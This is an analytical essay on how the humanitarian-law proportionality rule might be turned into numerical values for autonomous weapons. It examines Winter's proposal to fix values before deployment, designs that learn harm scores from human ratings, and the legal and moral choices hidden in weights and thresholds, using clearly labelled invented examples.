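# Who sets the values for civilian harm in an autonomous weapon's proportionality assessment, and whether a machine can be given them

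## The proportionality rule and the numbers a machine would need

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. It strikes when sensor readings match a stored target profile, such as the shape of a military vehicle or the signature of a radar. Armed forces already use such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), includes landmines and the rapid-firing systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Apart from mines, most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians and under a supervisor who can intervene. Militaries are now expanding the types of targets these weapons attack and the places where they are used. When civilians are nearby, the weapon's user must satisfy the proportionality rule, a central rule of humanitarian law, which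 governs how parties to an armed conflict fight.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack on a lawful military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Commanders apply it by judgement. A weapon that applied it by calculation would need figures for how much a death, a wound or a lasting trauma counts, and somebody would have to choose them. The legal scholar Elliot Winter proposes that people fix the values before deployment. Alternatively, a machine might learn them from human ratings, or commanders might set limits for each mission or type of target. Others hold that a person must do the weighing, in which case no set of figures would be enough.

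### What the treaty prohibits

The rule first appeared in writing in 1977, in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) applies when an attacker can expect to kill or injure civilians incidentally, or to damage civilian objects. It counts these harms singly and in combination, and prohibits the attack if they "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "refrain from deciding to launch" one that fails this test. As customary law, the rule also binds states that never joined the Protocol.

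Incidental harm means death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, that an attacker expects to cause without aiming at them. Aiming at civilians falls under a different prohibition, which involves no weighing. Military advantage is the gain weighed against incidental harm, and the treaty's adjectives narrow it. Gillard (2018), in the Chatham House paper *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, excludes political and economic benefits and the weakening of civilian morale. The gain must flow directly from the attack and cannot be speculative. Many states insist, however, on judging the advantage across an attack as a whole. The Allied diversionary attacks on the Pas de Calais in 1944 make sense only in light of the landing in Normandy, so a modern assessment of them would also count the landing's military advantage and incidental harm.

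The treaty does not define "excessive", and military manuals add little. The ICRC's original draft used "proportionate", which some states would not accept. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting of about twenty military, government and academic experts in Quebec. One of them credited the word "excessive" to Frits Kalshoven, a Dutch lawyer at the drafting conference, and said the delegates kept it without much discussion.

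Civilian deaths and a destroyed radar have no common unit, so "excessive" cannot simply mean "greater than". The manuals offer only easy cases. A Belgian manual says that bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city would be excessive. A Canadian one says that an airstrike on an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field would not be excessive, although the farmer may well die. Gillard finds no indication that the imbalance has to be significant before an attack becomes unlawful. The phrase "clearly excessive" belongs to the definition of a war crime and does not change the underlying rule. Between the easy cases, the attacker has a fairly broad margin of judgement, though the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol adds that in cases of hesitation the interests of civilians should prevail.

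The standard for that judgement is what a reasonable, well-informed commander would have concluded at the time. It comes from criminal trials, above all that of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making sensible use of what he or she knew, "could have expected excessive civilian casualties to result from the attack". Later texts replaced "person" with "commander". The test protects an attacker from being judged in hindsight, but it does not excuse wilful ignorance. It specifies whose point of view to use without defining "excessive", so it gives anyone writing software no quantity to work with.

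A numerical limit cannot be derived from decided cases either. In Galić the judges considered the shelling of a football match attended by about 200 people, many of them children. They thought the expected harm clearly excessive even though a significant number of soldiers were present. But they also found it unclear whether the attackers knew about the soldiers, and as Gillard points out, without a military target there was nothing to weigh the harm against. In 2011 the same tribunal held that shelling an enemy leader's apartment and a nearby area, both in residential districts, had been excessive. The appeal judges rejected that analysis the next year because it lacked a concrete assessment of the military advantage. In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor considered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, and reasoned that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths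 would not have been out of proportion to the loss of the fuel and the disruption of a regional command.

The suffering of enemy soldiers who are still fighting is not part of the comparison. Article 35(2) prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the ICRC classes it with the rules on weapons rather than the rules on attacks. A weapon that breaches it is unlawful even when no civilians are nearby. Lawyers disagree about whether the comparison should include soldiers who are already wounded or sick, since the law protects them from attack but the text of the proportionality rule mentions only civilians.

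### What counts as harm

Death is the simplest case, and physical injury is nearly as simple. The text sets no minimum for injury, so even a bruise counts, though as a slight one. An attacker has to count civilians of any nationality, including its own, whichever side controls the place where they live.

Damage to objects includes damage to homes, workshops and farmland and, on the view that Gillard calls prevailing, to parts of the natural environment such as forests and aquifers. Objects with both military and civilian uses are harder to assess. A power station that supplies both a barracks and a hospital is a military target, so damage to the station itself is not damage to a civilian object. Everyone accepts that patients who die when the power fails must count. Most of the experts in Quebec would also count the loss of the civilian use itself. Gillard finds no legal basis for that in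 the Protocol, so on her reading, if an army turns a one-room school into a communications post, the lost schooling does not count.

Lawyers disagree more about mental harm. According to Gisel, the experts agreed that inconvenience, stress and fear do not count in the assessment, but split over serious conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Those who would include them observed that the treaty's word "injury" is not limited to the body, and that doctors now rank mental health with physical health. Their opponents argued that the drafters did not intend this. The delegates of the 1970s knew what the Second World War had done to people's minds and banned attacks meant to spread terror, yet they did not agree to weigh mental injury under this rule. But two people who took part in the negotiations told Gillard that, as they remembered it, the subject had not come up, so its omission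 is poor evidence that the drafters decided to exclude it.

The practical objections to counting mental harm are harder to dismiss. People react very differently to the same explosion, and civilians who have lived through months of fighting may have trauma that no one can trace to a single strike. Supporters of counting it gave the example of an attack with explosive weapons beside a kindergarten, where lasting trauma among the children is easy to foresee. They also suggested that armies could eventually add statistical models of post-traumatic stress to the estimates they already make. Most of the state practice that Gillard examined leaves mental harm out. She could not establish whether states believe the law permits this or have merely found the estimate too difficult.

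A few experts in Quebec would also have excluded illness because they took "injury" to mean violent physical trauma. That position is difficult to hold, since it would require an attacker to count the blast injuries from a nuclear weapon but ignore the radiation sickness, a result that Gillard calls absurd.

When an attack harms people weeks or months later, it is often through illness. For example, a strike damages a power station, water purification stops, and disease spreads through a city. Specialists who drafted a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree how far to count such effects. Gillard argues that harm counts if it would not have happened but for the attack and a reasonable person in the attacker's place would have foreseen it, regardless of the delay or the number of steps. She excludes harm caused by someone else's conduct rather than by the attack's physical effects,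 such as an enemy's execution of prisoners in revenge. The ICRC also accepts no limit of time or distance. The treaty's wording supports them, because it requires the military advantage to be "direct" but does not require this of the harm. An attacker may take expected repairs into account, but Gillard would seldom give them much weight, and she thinks it perverse to justify more harm because aid agencies may relieve it.

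### Predictions, severity weights and the threshold

To apply this rule by calculation, a weapon would need three kinds of numbers. The first are predictions of how likely each harm is and how many people or objects it will affect. The second are severity weights, which set how much one kind of harm counts against another. The third is the excessiveness threshold, the ratio of harm to advantage above which the calculation would rule out the attack. In the simplest version, the weapon would multiply the expected number of each harm by its weight, add the results, divide the sum by a score for the military advantage, and compare the quotient with the threshold.

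No treaty prescribes this arithmetic. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strike on a radio relay in a town has a military advantage scored at 1 and that the threshold is 2. Suppose also that two programmers agree on every prediction but disagree about trauma.

| Harm | Expected number | Weight (programmer A) | Weighted harm (A) | Weight (programmer B) | Weighted harm (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
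| Death | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permanent disability | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Lasting mental trauma | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1.8 | | 2.8 |

Programmer A's weapon would attack and programmer B's would not. With the threshold at 3, both would attack. The programmers agree on what the strike will do to the town.

Predictions are mainly a question of fact. Armed forces already forecast incidental harm before a strike, through a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The existing methods are coarser than a calculating weapon would require. According to experts in Quebec, they do not distinguish between types of physical injury, so a table of severity weights would have little to apply to. Prediction also involves some choices. Somebody must decide how far to trace the effects of a strike, such as from a damaged power station to an epidemic, and how to treat a small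 chance of a great disaster. Multiplying the probability of harm by the number of deaths makes a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a hundred people equal to the certain death of one. Gillard says that less likely harm deserves less weight, which is compatible with multiplication but does not require it.

Severity weights are value choices. Gillard would give burns from an incendiary weapon more weight than light bruises from flying debris, and few would object, but medical data can't settle how much more, or how many burns equal one death. Leaving out a harm is also a value choice. One expert in Quebec thought it impossible to contemplate mental harm great enough to make an attack disproportionate, which in a calculation amounts to a weight at or near zero. Under the British military manual, civilians who choose to stand in front of a military target as human shields still count in the assessment,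 but their deaths get less weight, and a programmer would have to put a figure on the reduction.

Legal writing often uses the word "weight" for more than how much a harm matters. Gillard uses it for likelihood and severity together, and also for circumstances such as overstretched clinics, which make a treatable blast wound more likely to kill or disable. This mixture causes no problem for a commander who forms one overall judgement. In software, the state of the clinics belongs with the predictions, because it affects what will happen to the wounded but not how much a death or disability matters.

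The threshold is also a value choice, and it has to be set together with the weights. Multiplying the threshold and every severity weight by ten changes no verdict. A threshold of 1, at which harm counts as excessive once its score exceeds that of the advantage, has no special standing, because its meaning depends on the units someone chose for scoring each side. The score for military advantage, like the score for harm, combines a prediction with a value judgement. How likely the strike is to destroy the relay is a prediction, while how much the loss of the relay is worth depends on the commander's plan and on a judgement about its importance.

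Existing military procedure does not set the threshold at which harm becomes excessive. Collateral damage estimation forecasts the harm for the commander and can help in assigning values to it, but Gillard argues that deciding whether the harm is excessive remains a value judgement that no mechanical formula can produce. She nevertheless urges armed forces to develop methods for assigning weight. After a strike, investigators can compare the predicted deaths with the actual ones and correct the model, but a death count cannot show that 0.1 was the wrong weight for a trauma or that 2 was the wrong threshold.

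## The proposal that people fix the values before deployment

In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), Elliot Winter of Newcastle Law School proposes that a team of people choose the numerical values before the weapon leaves its base. Winter argues that a machine could then apply the proportionality rule by arithmetic, because people would already have made every value judgement the arithmetic depends on.

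### From Bentham's sum to a targeting rule

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form in the late eighteenth century, judged an action by whether it adds more to people's happiness than it takes away. Winter reads proportionality as a similar test of whether an attack brings more gain than harm. He concludes from this resemblance that the two principles share the same foundations, and that the methods Bentham devised for reforming the criminal law can be used on the battlefield.

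A utilitarian calculation gives the wrong result if it omits relevant harms or gains, so Winter includes both by default. He therefore agrees with the many states that judge military advantage across an attack as a whole, provided they take an equally broad view of harm and count the long-term effects on civilians' physical and mental health. States have been very reluctant to do that, and he calls their position "perverse". But he leaves each state to decide what counts, and he accepts that states have good reason to hesitate over psychological harm, which is harder to predict than physical injury.

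A full utilitarian sum would also count the pressure an attack puts on the enemy to accept a ceasefire, which the usual reading of the treaty excludes. In 2005, however, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims from the war between those two countries, found an Ethiopian attack on a power station proportionate partly because Ethiopia intended it to push Eritrea towards a ceasefire. Winter treats the question as unsettled.

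The next step is to find a common unit. Michael Newton and Larry May, who wrote a book on proportionality in international law, suggest expressing the value of a military objective as lives protected or saved, and Winter adopts the idea. The gain from destroying a tank is then the friendly lives and property it would otherwise have destroyed. Even with lives and injuries on both sides, somebody still has to decide how a short agony compares with a long disability, or one death with many wounds. Winter makes these comparisons using the seven "circumstances" by which Bentham measured pleasure and pain in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The examples in the right-hand column below are illustrations and do not come from Winter or Bentham.

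| Dimension | What it measures | Example from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the pleasure or pain is | A deep burn counts for more than a bruise |
| Duration | How long it lasts | A limp for life counts for more than a limp for a month |
| Certainty | How likely it is | A person beside the target is likelier to die than a person two streets away |
| Propinquity | How soon it comes | A wound comes at once, an illness from polluted water weeks later |
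| Fecundity | The chance that more of the same kind will follow | An amputation leads to further operations and further pain |
| Purity | The chance that nothing of the opposite kind will follow | Destroying a radar saves soldiers but provokes a reprisal that kills others, so the gain is impure |
| Extent | How many people it affects | A blast reaches one house or a whole street |

Bentham's procedure is to add up the pleasures and pains that an act causes one person, strike a balance, repeat this for everyone affected, and then balance the totals. Winter would have the weapon do the same with gains and harms. He describes the seven dimensions as a starting point and does not adapt them to the law. Propinquity, or nearness in time, fits the law badly. It would make deaths from an epidemic that follows a strike on a power station count for less the later they occur, whereas Gillard and the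 ICRC both hold that foreseeable harm counts however late it arrives. The dimension of certainty already accounts for doubt about distant events, so there is no legal reason to discount them a second time.

Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole process before every moral judgement or court decision. He thought people should keep it in view and follow it as closely as they could. Winter acknowledges this but replies that microprocessors can now do at high speed what Bentham's readers could not. That speed helps with adding up the figures, but it does not supply the figures for intensity.

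### Why people should choose, and why beforehand

Winter proposes that people choose the values because he thinks machines cannot. In his view, a machine carries out calculations, however complex, without grasping what proportionality is about, and he expects this to remain true for decades. His evidence is a survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, for which Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of specialists in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people and received 170 responses. The median answers put the chance at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Winter infers that advanced machine cognition is at least twenty years away.

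The survey does not support "at least". The median respondent gave such a machine an even chance of existing by 2040 and a one-in-ten chance by 2022, four years after the article came out. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) also criticizes the sample, counting only 29 leading AI researchers among the 170 respondents, compared with 72 people from a conference devoted to building human-level AI.

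The skew mattered less than it might have, because the leading researchers' date for an even chance was 2050, only ten years later than the conference's. The larger problem is that Müller and Bostrom deliberately asked about behaviour, and a machine that does most jobs well might still not understand suffering. AI has also advanced so much since 2013 that the forecast is little help in judging present machines.

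Other arguments for the proposal do not depend on this premise. A commander judges under uncertainty and often at personal risk. A team of policy makers, lawyers, ethicists and officers could settle the values calmly in advance, and a weapon would apply them without any wish to save itself. Winter also hopes that states would publish the values and that publicity would encourage them to give civilian harm more weight. States might also agree on values, either among many of them in peacetime or between two enemies at the outbreak of war. He thinks such agreements are more achievable than a ban on autonomous weapons, which 22 states supported in 2018, none of them a global military power.

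He answers doubts about whether a number can represent a death by saying that governments already use one. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets the "value of a statistical life" at $9.6 million, for officials to use when comparing the cost of a safety measure with the deaths it would prevent.

The case for deliberating beforehand is strong, provided the team can agree. But Winter goes too far when he says that fixed numbers replace an individual's subjective judgement with something more objective, because they only make the judgement uniform. A commander who undervalues trauma does so only in the strikes he or she orders, whereas a weight of zero for trauma affects every strike by every copy of the weapon. The article also does not discuss the risk of publishing the values. An enemy who knew the weights and the threshold could work out how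 many civilians to keep near a command post to protect it from attack.

### An invented strike

Suppose a weapon scores each harm by multiplying its probability, the number of people it affects, its intensity and its duration in years, which correspond to Bentham's certainty, extent, intensity and duration. Intensity runs on an invented scale from 0 to 1, with death at 1, and a death lasts for as many years as the person would otherwise have lived. The weapon scores the gain in the same way, counting it as lives saved.

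| Effect of the strike | Probability | People | Intensity | Years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a civilian | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 12 |
| Injury to civilians | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Harm without trauma** | | | | | **17** |
| Trauma among civilians | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| **Harm with trauma** | | | | | **67** |
| **Gain: one soldier's life saved** | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 40 | **32** |

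The ratio of harm to gain is 17 to 32, or 0.53, without the trauma and 67 to 32, or 2.09, with it. At a threshold of 1, including the trauma changes the weapon's decision from attacking to holding fire. The trauma is only half as intense as the injuries, but it makes up three quarters of the total harm because it affects many people for a long time.

A state that followed Winter's default of inclusion would count the trauma, and its weapon would not attack. If another state found mental harm too hard to forecast, it would leave the trauma out and its weapon would attack. Both could say they had followed Winter's method, since he lets each state decide what to count.

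The threshold matters just as much. The weapon would strike at a threshold of 3 and hold fire at 0.5, whether or not the trauma is counted. Putting more weight on harm, as Winter hopes states will do, has the same effect as lowering the threshold. If states agreed to double every harm weight, 0.53 would become 1.06, and at a threshold of 1 the weapon would hold fire even without the trauma.

### Age and the rules for driverless cars

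Counting in years gives an older civilian's death less weight than a younger one's, which many people would reject. If the civilian in the example had 10 years left instead of 40, the death would score 3 instead of 12, the harm without trauma would fall to 8, and the ratio would fall from 0.53 to 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore prevent the strike if the civilian had 40 years left but allow it if the civilian had 10. The method also increases the gain when the soldiers an attack saves are young, as soldiers usually are.

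The rules for driverless cars that Winter draws on forbid this. He looks to cars because their software also determines who gets hurt when a crash is unavoidable. Mercedes-Benz said in 2016 that its cars would save the occupant first. Winter rejects that model for weapons because always favouring one side is incompatible with weighing harm against gain. He finds more promise in the work of a German government commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and he sees the beginnings of a qualified utilitarian solution in this.

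The ninth rule of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving strictly prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. The second rule puts the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations. Under the eighth, nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. Winter reports the ban on distinguishing by personal characteristics and the refusal to program such choices, but does not mention that applying Bentham's dimension of duration to deaths makes the victims' ages relevant again.

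He also says that under the German rules, control returns to the driver in the hardest cases, which may not be possible with a weapon if time is short or the enemy is jamming its signals. But the eighth rule does not mention such a handover, and the nineteenth requires a vehicle in an emergency to reach a safe condition without human help.

The commission's reason for allowing software to minimise injuries does not apply to weapons either. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination. Before any accident, nobody knows who the victims will be, and the programming lowers the risk equally for every road user, so it serves the interests even of those it later harms. A military strike, by contrast, raises the risk to civilians near the target, and the benefit goes to the attacker's soldiers. The commission also refused to conclude that a machine may sacrifice one person to save several,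 and it could not agree on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and some are bound to die.

The example of driverless cars therefore supports Winter's proposal less than he claims. This does not make the proposal unlawful, because humanitarian law accepts some foreseeable civilian deaths, while German road law does not. A programmer could avoid the problem of age by scoring every death at the same number of years and using actual duration only for injuries, but that would be another value choice and would depart from Bentham.

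### Whether the rule is utilitarian

Winter mentions several objections to utilitarianism, including A. J. Ayer's point that pleasant things can be bad, Kant's ethics of duty, and the crimes that governments have justified by the greater good. He grants that many of these objections are well founded but thinks they are irrelevant, because proportionality "simply is a utilitarian principle" and a weapon must apply the law as it stands. His argument therefore depends on whether he has described the law correctly.

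He is partly right, because the rule compares the good effects of an attack with the bad ones. But it is not Bentham's principle, because it leaves out enemy soldiers who are still fighting, and a utilitarian sum includes everyone the act affects. Suppose the invented strike is certain to kill five such soldiers, each with 40 years left. Bentham would add those 200 years to the harm, and even without counting the trauma, the ratio would rise to 6.78. Few attacks on troops would pass such a test.

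Winter still counts soldiers' suffering, because he treats the ban on superfluous injury as part of proportionality. The philosopher Jeff McMahan separates the two. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, he imagines a soldier who is about to kill a thousand people, and two weapons that would stop him equally well. One causes an injury that soon heals and the other causes lifelong pain. Using the second would be wrong because the first was available, even though lifelong pain for one attacker is not out of proportion to a thousand lives. Identifying unnecessary suffering requires comparing different ways of reaching the same goal, which a ratio for a single attack cannot do.

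Winter also changes the test. The treaty prohibits "excessive" harm, but he writes that the harm must not exceed the gain, which means a threshold of 1 when both are measured in the same unit. He does not argue for this change. Some would set the threshold higher, because harm can be somewhat greater than the gain without being excessive. Others would set it much lower. According to McMahan, certain utilitarian theories allow harming some people to prevent only slightly greater harm to others, but the more common moral view is that the harm prevented must be substantially greater. On that view, a ratio of 0.53 might already be too high. This moral argument does not settle what the treaty means, but it shows that a threshold of 1 is itself a moral position.

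Other writers doubt that the law rests on utilitarian foundations. *In Search of Humanity* (van de Put, 2023) argues that humanitarian law fits better with the theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle and considers people's complaints one by one instead of adding them together. This could change the verdict on the invented strike, where the trauma outweighs everything else only because the method adds up a hundred people's suffering. A follower of Scanlon might refuse to add it. A text from the International Society for Military Ethics in Europe describes an approach, which it attributes to the ICRC, that starts from the protection of victims rather than from military advantage. The text describes this as a minority view that is gaining ground.

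Aharon Barak, as president of Israel's Supreme Court, called the proportionality test "values-based" in a case about targeted killings. KCIS (2024) concludes that the test does not lend itself to calculation. Winter could answer that his team would balance the values when it chose the numbers, so the machine would only have to do the arithmetic. That answer works only if the team can foresee the situations in which the numbers will be used.

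### Lives saved as the measure of advantage

Restating the gain as lives saved makes the comparison much easier, but it assumes that an attacker may count its own soldiers' lives as military advantage. Lawyers have not settled this. Gisel records that the Quebec meeting gave a whole session to whether the protection of troops, especially troops under fire, is relevant to the assessment. If it is not, the gain of 32 in the example disappears and the strike needs some other justification. If soldiers' lives count equally with civilians' lives, an army may, at a threshold of 1, accept one expected civilian death for each soldier it expects to save. Winter takes the unit from Newton and May and treats it as a solution without discussing this problem.

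Many military advantages also have no obvious value in lives. Capturing a bridge may shorten a campaign and save hundreds of people, or it may make no difference. To assign a figure, a programmer would have to forecast the rest of the campaign, even though the treaty requires the advantage to be concrete and direct. Judging the advantage across an attack as a whole, as Winter prefers, makes the forecast longer.

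The number of lives saved also depends on what would have happened without the strike. If the enemy tank would have attacked a convoy, destroying it saves the people in the convoy, but it may save nobody if the convoy could have taken another road. McMahan once thought it might be enough to compare an act with doing nothing, but now doubts that any general formula gives the right comparison in every case. A commander can choose a sensible comparison in each case, but a weapon would need a rule for choosing one, and that rule could change the gain as much as any severity weight.

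### The missing values

Winter says at the start that he will not specify the final algorithms, and the article contains no severity weights or worked calculation. He asks how the loss of one life compares with the prevention of a dozen serious injuries, and leaves the question to the team. This is a fair limit for a legal article, but it means he has not shown that any particular set of values would produce acceptable verdicts.

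The guidance he cites for the value of a life does contain an answer. The US Department of Transportation rates injuries by their severity and duration and expresses each class as a fraction of a death:

| Class of injury | Fraction of a death |
|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 |
| Moderate | 0.047 |
| Serious | 0.105 |
| Severe | 0.266 |
| Critical | 0.593 |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 |

A dozen serious injuries count as 1.26 deaths, so preventing them would slightly outweigh the loss of one life. If doctors classed the same injuries as moderate, the total would be 0.56, and preventing them would no longer outweigh that loss. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses the same fractions. So Winter is right that officials can write down severity weights and use them routinely. But these weights are for accidental injuries, and a team that wanted to count the trauma of people who had lived through an airstrike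 would need another source for the weights.

The 9.6 million dollars is a weaker precedent. According to the US Department of Transportation, the figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, "not the valuation of life as such". In the department's example, someone who would pay 1,000 dollars to lower the yearly risk of death by one in 10,000 has a value of a statistical life of 10 million dollars. The official figure comes from nine studies of the extra wages that American workers receive for riskier jobs. The department warns that a constant value is not appropriate for substantially larger risks. The civilian in the invented strike faces a 0.3 chance of death, 3,000 times the risk in the department's example. The workers are also compensated for the danger they face, unlike people who live near a military target.

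The guidance also raises the value by 1% for each 1% rise in real earnings. The US Department of Transportation applies one figure to everyone in the country, whatever their age or income. If an army used the same method to estimate a separate value for each country, it would give a civilian in a poor country a lower value than one of its own soldiers, but the proportionality rule protects civilians of every nationality. Winter cites the figure only to show that officials already put precise numbers on life, and does not propose using dollar values in a weapon. Officials use these numbers for a different purpose. The department says its values "do not establish a threshold dividing justifiable from unjustifiable actions", and a weapon would need such a threshold.

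Official values also change. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at 13.7 million dollars for 2024, because prices and incomes have risen. Governments can also stop using such values. Winter's second precedent is the US Environmental Protection Agency. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that when the agency sets limits on air pollution, it will no longer calculate the economic value of better health and will consider only the costs to industry. A government could drop a weight on civilian harm in the same way if the weight existed only in its own guidance, which strengthens the case for Winter's suggestion of agreements between states.

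## Designs in which a machine learns values from human ratings

Winter's team would have to write down how many burns equal a death. People find such questions hard in the abstract, but they can usually say how bad a particular outcome is. A machine could learn from many such ratings and estimate how people would rate new outcomes. In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers proposed a targeting system of this kind in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. They wanted to show that a program could apply the legal rules, but did not claim that anyone could yet build all the system's parts.

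### From a list of attacks to a verdict

The system uses information from sensors and intelligence reports to list the possible attacks, each with its own target, weapon and timing. It predicts each attack's possible results and their probabilities. It then scores each result on several values, such as civilian lives and military advantage. A "value" here means anything that a result can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. Finally, the system multiplies each score by the result's probability and adds up the products.

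Suppose a strike has a 69% chance of hurting nobody, a 30% chance of killing one civilian, and a 1% chance of igniting a fuel store and killing a hundred. If each death scores 10, the 30% chance of one death adds 3 points to the expected harm and the 1% chance of a hundred deaths adds 10, for a total of 13.

The system then applies three legal tests from Additional Protocol I. In the table, IH is the expected incidental harm, MA is the expected military advantage, and x and y are possible attacks.

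| Test | Article | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between targets | 57(3) | If MA(x) ≈ MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y), select x; otherwise select y |
| Proportionality | 57(2)(a)(iii) | x is legal if IH(x) / MA(x) ≤ p; otherwise it is illegal |
| Minimisation of harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Select y if IH(y) / MA(y) < IH(x) / MA(x) for every other attack x |

Article 57(3) requires an attacker who can gain a similar advantage from several targets to choose the one that endangers civilians least. The formula goes further because it also selects y when the two advantages are very different. In the proportionality test, p is the excessiveness threshold. The minimisation test selects the attack with the least harm per unit of advantage.

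Two more filters remove attacks that would break a weapons treaty or fall short of the commander's goals. The system then ranks any remaining attacks by military advantage.

### How ratings become scores

Annotators, people who label examples for a learning program, would give each result a number for every value. A regression model, which fits a mathematical function to examples, would use those numbers to score new results. A later version of the design, described in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), also allows a hand-written formula, which is closer to Winter's proposal.

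Zurek and colleagues give a good reason for a machine to learn values from cases. Any commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, and a simple formula can express that. It is less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. A commander who bombed the hotel because the enemy's high command was meeting there could probably not say how much weight they gave to each additional injured civilian. Judgements about many different cases might reveal such weights even when people can't state them directly.

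But those judgements would not all agree. Zurek and colleagues accept that equally reasonable commanders may reach different conclusions about the same attack, and the law allows this. A regression model gives one score for each result, so somebody has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

Suppose ten annotators rate lasting trauma on a scale where a death is 1. Seven give it 0 and three give it 0.5, so the mean is 0.15 and the median is 0. In the earlier example of the radio relay, ten people suffered lasting trauma, the other harm came to 1.8, and the threshold was 2. The total stays at 1.8 if the weapon uses the median, so it attacks, but rises to 3.3 if it uses the mean, so it holds fire. An engineer could make this choice without noticing, because a model trained to minimise squared errors tends to predict the mean rating, while one trained to minimise absolute errors tends to predict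 the median.

Neither version of the design specifies who the annotators should be. Artillery officers, humanitarian lawyers and people who have lived through airstrikes might rate the same wound very differently. Zurek and colleagues suggest collecting the ratings with a method like one developed for online democratic deliberation. That could include more people, but somebody would still have to choose the participants and combine their answers.

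People also make several other choices that affect the verdict:

| Choice | What it affects | Who makes it, according to the two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Which values to score | Whether harms such as trauma count at all | The designers, who give examples but no final list |
| Annotators, their instructions and their scale | How bad each harm appears | Not stated |
| Method of merging ratings | Whether a minority's view has any effect | Not stated |
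| Probability below which the system ignores a result | Whether unlikely disasters count | Not stated |
| How close two advantages must be to count as similar | When the choice-of-target test applies | Not stated |
| Goal thresholds | The least advantage worth an attack | The commander |
| p | How much harm a given advantage can justify | Not stated |

The probability cutoff comes from the 2023 version, in which the system considers only results with a reasonable chance of happening. With a cutoff of 2%, the system would ignore the explosion at the fuel store, and the expected harm of that strike would fall from 13 to 3.

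The commander's goals can rule out a lawful attack that would gain too little to be worthwhile. In the 2022 version, they also affect how results are scored, since an objective's importance depends on the plan. The 2023 version lets the commander set a minimum score for civilians too, which would limit harm whatever the advantage.

Kwik and colleagues keep the legal tests as explicit formulas so that people can later check why the system approved an attack. They accept less transparent methods, such as neural networks, for scoring harm and advantage, because lawyers regard a commander's own assessments of these as qualitative and subjective. This puts the value judgements in the part that is hardest to inspect. An investigator could see that a ratio of 0.5 exceeded a threshold of 0.45, but might not be able to tell why a child's burns had scored 2. Zurek and colleagues recognise this problem,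 calling the evaluation of results, rather than the legal tests, the "key technical and moral challenge". They leave open whether labelling data in advance amounts to human control.

### When the less harmful attack fails

Suppose p is 0.45 and a commander has two possible attacks. Each point of harm stands for one wounded civilian, and all the wounds are equally serious.

| Attack | Military advantage | Incidental harm | Harm / advantage | Proportionality test | Minimisation test |
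|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | Fail | Fail |

The system approves A and rejects B, although B would wound half as many people.

The proportionality result could be consistent with the law. The law compares the harm from each attack with that attack's advantage, so two wounded civilians may be excessive for a small gain while four are not excessive for a large one. Article 57(3) does not require the commander to choose B either, because the two advantages are not similar.

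The minimisation result is harder to defend. If p were 0.6, both attacks would be proportionate, but the system would still reject B because A has the lower ratio. A commander who needed an advantage of only 4 would have to choose A and wound four people instead of two. The treaty requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, but it has no rule that they must get the most advantage for each person harmed.

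Kwik and colleagues point out that an attacker may reject a precaution that would sacrifice too much military advantage. This can justify choosing A, but it does not make B unlawful. A formula closer to the treaty would choose the least harmful of the proportionate attacks that meet the commander's goal. With p at 0.6, it would choose B if an advantage of 4 were enough and A if the operation required 8. The choice would then depend heavily on the goal, so a commander could justify more harm by asking for more advantage than the operation required.

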